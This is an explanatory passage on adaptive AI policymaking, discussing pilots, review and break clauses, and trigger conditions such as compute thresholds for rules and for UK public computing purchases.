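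Venture capital investors commonly fund start-ups in stages and stop if the results disappoint. Governments often run pilots but rarely stop them over poor results. Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend that governments test AI policies in pilots and revise them according to what happens. They answer the objection that this leads to endless pilots and no decisions by citing South Korea's response to Covid-19, in which the government acted quickly and kept adjusting measures such as drive-through testing. The example shows that a government can act quickly and still revise its policy, but South Korea had new infection counts every day. A government testing an AI tool may wait a year for results, so it needs to decide in advance what result would make it stop.

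A review clause sets a date or event at which a government must reconsider a decision. The break clause in the NHS contract with Palantir works this way. American regulators revised their nuclear safety rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, and Oldenburg and Papyshev offer this as a possible model for AI. They note that people often describe an AI catastrophe as final, with no second chance, and reply that most AI failures today can be observed and corrected. They leave open whether the comparison with nuclear power holds. If a disaster could be final, a government would need to put some protection against it in place in advance, as well as holding regular reviews.

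A government can also write down the condition that will bring a rule into force. People who disagree about whether a danger is coming can still agree on what to do if it comes. The European Commission proposed something similar for the AI Act, whose high-risk duties would have begun once the technical standards were ready, but Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its trigger at 10^26 operations of computing used to train a model. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process rules, where a mistake means some extra paperwork for a company. Oldenburg and Papyshev object that the thresholds equate computing power with danger. Such thresholds also go out of date quickly, because developers keep getting more from the same amount of computing.

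Triggers would work for spending as well. As the UK government expands its public computers for AI researchers, it could order each new batch of chips only after researchers had filled most of the existing machines for, say, six months. The government would still reach its twentyfold target on time if demand grew as fast as Clifford expects, and taxpayers would not have paid for unused chips if it grew more slowly.
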